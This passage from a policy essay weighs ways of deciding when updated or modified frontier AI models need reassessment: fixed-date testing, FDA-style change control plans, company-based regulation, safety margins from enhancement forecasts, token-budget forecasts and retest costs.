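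Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law applies only when a model has dangerous properties, developers have a reason to avoid investigating those properties. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the tests itself and requiring them for every version of a model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count better prompts, scaffolding or new ways of sampling answers as changes to a model. Their trigger would therefore miss cases A and C, where the weights stay the same. A regulator could apply the same comparison to the complete system, including its tools and token budget, but someone would have to know that the system had changed.

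They call measuring the change in behaviour "moderately burdensome" and would like to predict that change from the cost, compute or data of a modification. Researchers would apply each common modification method at several strengths to several models, measure how much behaviour changes, and set a limit only if the strength predicts the change. The experiments would need to treat gains and losses separately, because adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one.

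### Testing by the calendar

Reassessing a model on a fixed date doesn't require anyone to judge whether a change is significant. Like the European code's six-monthly reports, it can also detect gradual gains that nobody at the company chose to make.

An obvious objection is that those reports waste effort. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission on a draft of the code, called them "not risk-based" and proposed that companies instead update them after major shifts in a model's risk profile. That would save work, but a company might not notice a major shift unless it had a regular reason to look.

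How often a company can test depends on how long the tests take. If a full assessment takes 20 business days, two a year would occupy a team for about a sixth of its working time, four for about a third, and twelve for nearly all of it. Even with monthly assessments, a gain that appeared just after one would go unexamined for a month, so companies would still need light tests before each release.

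### Changes agreed in advance

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device generally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A change in the law now lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application.

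FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar by the agency's staff, explains the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the manufacturer will release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, compared with the unmodified device.

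Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the update followed the plan's methods and met its pass marks. If so, the manufacturer releases the update and keeps a record. If not, it usually needs a new application.

The FDA's staff gave the example of a system that highlights possible cancers in medical images. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that processes images 20% faster and is equally accurate needs no new application. Changing the dose of the imaging drug requires a new application, because the change could affect safety and the plan does not mention it.

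European law has a similar arrangement for high-risk AI systems that keep learning in use. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned for them and included them in the first assessment. A substantial modification requires the provider to complete a new assessment and wait for a new certificate, according to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial. These rules do not apply to general-purpose models themselves.

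A plan for a general-purpose model might cover case B. The developer and the regulator could agree to allow reinforcement learning updates that use up to 5% of the original compute. Before each release, the developer would run a fixed set of hacking tasks with 100 million tokens per attempt. It could release the update if the score stayed within 5 points of the last full assessment and the model refused harmful requests as often as before. Any other result would require a full assessment. A medical plan mostly has to stop a device getting worse, but a higher hacking score would mean a more dangerous model, so this plan needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

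Such a plan requires agreement on what counts as significant before the company has a finished update waiting for release. Routine updates and fixes can then go out quickly, and a regulator can check afterwards whether the company followed the plan.

An agreed plan may not be able to cover a model that people use for almost anything. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that manufacturers can test and that keep the device within its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. The plan above avoids some of this difficulty because the developer tests each finished version. However, it would miss an improvement in a dangerous skill that none of the agreed tests measure.

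Britain's medical regulator, the MHRA, discussed such plans with doctors, companies and researchers in February 2026. One product they considered was a language model that summarises patients' notes. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records strong agreement that several minor changes could together alter a device's risks, though participants did not know when such changes would make it a new product. They also thought a plan should exclude any change whose effects the manufacturer could not monitor. This rule would exclude much of the outside scaffolding in case C.

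Few manufacturers have used the American plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for. The researchers could not say why so few manufacturers used the plans. Preparation time may be one reason, since lawyers quoted by Eglovitch (2025), in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs*, warned companies not to underestimate it. AI developers release updates much more often than most device makers, so they would have more to gain from such plans, but there is little experience yet to show that the plans work well for language models.

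### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law that would apply to any company that spends a large amount on advanced AI, for example $1 billion a year on research and development. The company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or offering, whether or not the model was new, and on how it had tested for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

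The rule would apply whether the company described the decision as a new model, an update or a new product built around an old model. It would cover both Case A and Case B, even though the developer changes the weights in only one of them. It would also cover risks outside any single model, such as a stolen training method or a group of small models that are more dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

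Companies might try to stay below the limit by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be easy to notice. If dangerous capabilities spread to smaller firms, they think company-based rules would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit that they have no very good solution for the remaining risks. The outside firm in case D, with its $7 million of chips, spends less than a hundredth of their suggested limit.

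The proposal also still depends on the word "substantial". A developer no longer has to decide whether it has made a new model, but it has to judge whether a decision is likely to bring a large gain in capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that capabilities would remain hard to measure. Under their version, disputes would at least be about that measurement, and the regular reports would let the company later disclose a gain it first thought minor.

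The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that relying on companies' own procedures has a poor record. It says the top three companies have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. A stricter form of company-based regulation would have a self-regulatory body make binding rules for every frontier developer, under a government supervisor. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is actively considering such a body. It could write a common definition of a substantial capability gain and revise it faster than a legislature could, but critics fear that the industry would capture it.

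### Leaving room for later gains

METR has proposed adding a safety margin to test results to allow for improvements by the developer or outsiders before the next round of tests. If the first assessment uses large token budgets, strong scaffolding and fine-tuning, and safeguards start well below the dangerous level of capability, many later changes need no new assessment. This approach is the only one of the five that still helps after somebody has downloaded or stolen the weights.

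Choosing the margin requires a forecast. Lifland, Becker and Campos attempted one for the organisation SaferAI in March 2024, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They extended Davidson and colleagues' list of techniques, and included techniques that used up to 10% of the original training compute and up to 100 times the usual inference compute. R1's additional training would have been within the 10% limit.

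They first reduced each technique's compute-equivalent gain to what they guessed it would be worth on an average task. Then they discounted techniques that overlap. A web browser, for example, was worth 8 times the training compute. A method for retrieving similar text, worth 2 on its own, did much the same job, so they raised it to the power 0.2 before multiplying:

8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 9

Adding Toolformer's collection of tools brought the total for tools to 16. By late 2023, their totals for the five types of technique were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. They combined these in the same spirit, counting the largest in full and each further one less:

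169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 46,000

Simple multiplication would have given almost a billion, so the result depends heavily on the discount. Lifland and colleagues estimated from the combined figure's growth since 2020 that such techniques add about one order of magnitude of compute-equivalent gain a year. Other discounts they considered defensible gave between 0.6 and 1.6 orders of magnitude a year. The table converts these rates to safety margins, expressed as multiples of training compute.

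| Assumed gain per year | Margin for six months | Margin for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 orders of magnitude | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 order of magnitude | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1.6 orders of magnitude | 6.3 times | 40 times |

The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would have lasted almost 16 months at the slowest rate and less than six months at the fastest.

Lifland and colleagues did not want readers to take their central estimate too seriously. Many of their inputs are guesses, researchers tend to publish results for a technique on the tasks where it works best, and later techniques often use more inference compute. The forecast also predates reasoning models. They expect returns to diminish if the base model stays the same. For example, they think no later technique could plausibly make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They came to regard compute-equivalent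 gain as a seriously flawed measure for long forecasts, and recommend tracking scores on dangerous tasks directly.

### A forecast from token budgets

A tester can do that for inference compute with a few runs at different budgets. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it solves half of a set of 50 hacking tasks, and expects that within a year some customers will use a billion tokens per task. The developer tries the model once on each task at each of three token budgets.

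| Tokens per task | Measured score | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% | 19% |
| 10 million | 34% | 32% |
| 100 million | 44% | 45% |
| 1 billion | Not tested | 58% |

The straight line that fits the three scores best is:

score = 19 + 13 × log₁₀(tokens in millions)

Each tenfold increase in tokens adds 13 points. The line reaches 50% at about 240 million tokens, so the developer should strengthen its safeguards now or test at a higher budget, even though the model has not reached the dangerous level in any test.

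With only 50 runs at each budget, random variation alone gives the 58% forecast a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points, if the results at different budgets are independent.

It would also be wrong if scores levelled off. Many failed runs in McFadyen and colleagues' tests ended with the model repeating the same answer. If that began to happen here at 200 million tokens, the score would stop rising at about 49%, and the developer would have added safeguards it did not strictly need.

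An update could make the forecast too low, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose a round of reinforcement learning raises the line and makes it steeper, so that the score becomes 30 + 16 × log₁₀(tokens in millions). The forecast for a billion tokens rises from 58% to 78%. More importantly, the updated model reaches 50% at about 18 million tokens, less than a tenth of the earlier figure and well within the budgets already tested. A steeper line is plausible because AISI found that newer models gain more from higher limits. Such a forecast can cover case A, but the developer has to fit a new line after case B.

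### What a retest costs

The computing for a retest can be cheap. AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. That is a small fraction of the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on R1's additional training. Staff time costs more, at $200,000 if ten specialists each spend 20 business days on a full assessment at $1,000 a day. Delaying the release might cost the company even more.

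Suppose a full assessment costs $1 million, including the cost of delay. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage, apart from deaths and injuries. If one in a hundred undetected dangerous gains caused that much damage, each undetected gain would cost society $10 million on average, and a full assessment would be worthwhile whenever an update had more than a 10% chance of producing one. A $10,000 light test that could catch the gain would be worthwhile above a 0.1% chance. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the difference in cost is a good argument for giving every update a light test and doing a full assessment only when the results are suspicious.

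A long wait can also be harmful, because some updates repair safeguards. Making customers wait 20 business days for the corrected version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have increased the risk if the early variant, which rarely refused dangerous requests, had already been on sale. The MHRA notes that under Britain's current medical device rules, even limited changes may trigger a reassessment and so slow improvement. A sensible rule would let a company release an urgent fix after light tests and finish the assessment afterwards. Returning to an earlier version that passed should need no new assessment unless the conditions it runs in have changed.

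Slow tests also encourage companies to hold back updates and release them together. Combining four updates into one release would avoid three assessments, or 60 business days of testing, but users would wait longer for the first improvement and testers would find it harder to trace a problem to its cause. But testing the updates together can reveal harm that changes cause only in combination, as in GPT-4o's sycophantic update.

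Companies may instead choose changes that avoid the rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a firm might tune a model's prompts rather than its weights so it can argue that it has not substantially modified the system, even when the effect is the same. A rule based on the change in capability leaves less room for this than one based on the method used.

### The four cases under existing rules and proposals

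No single proposal handles all four cases well, but several can be combined. A developer could first test with a large budget and a margin, then test each update lightly under an agreed plan, and reassess on a fixed date in case it had missed something. The table shows when each approach would lead to a new assessment or, for California's law and company-based regulation, a new disclosure. The top three rows list rules in force.

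| Rule or proposal | A: ten times the tokens | B: 5% reinforcement learning update | C: outside scaffolding | D: outside fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European code | If it undermines the earlier case for accepting the risks | On the same condition | On the same condition, once the developer has grounds to believe it | Possibly, once the developer learns of it |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | If the modification is substantial | No | Probably not; unclear if the developer hosts the version |
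| Companies' own policies | Clearest at OpenAI, if earlier reports no longer apply | If the company judges the gain large enough | No clear trigger | No clear trigger, though OpenAI may reassess before offering fine-tuning |
| Limit of 15% of training compute | No | No | No | No |
| Declared token budget | Yes | No | No | No |
| Change in behaviour, as Pacchiardi and colleagues measure it | No | If the change passes the threshold | No | If the change passes the threshold and somebody measures it |
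| Fixed six-month date | At the next date | At the next date | At the next date, if testers use current scaffolding | At the next date, if the developer has access to the version |
| Agreed change plan | Only if the budget is outside the plan or the model fails its tests | Only if the update is outside the plan or fails its tests | Hard to include in a plan | Only if the outside firm has to have a plan |
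| Company-based regulation, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose | If a substantial gain is likely | If a substantial gain is likely | In the next regular report, if the developer has discovered the gain | In the next regular report, if the developer has discovered the gain |
| Large first test with a margin | Only above the tested budget | If the gain may exceed the margin | If the gain may exceed the margin | If the gain may exceed the margin |
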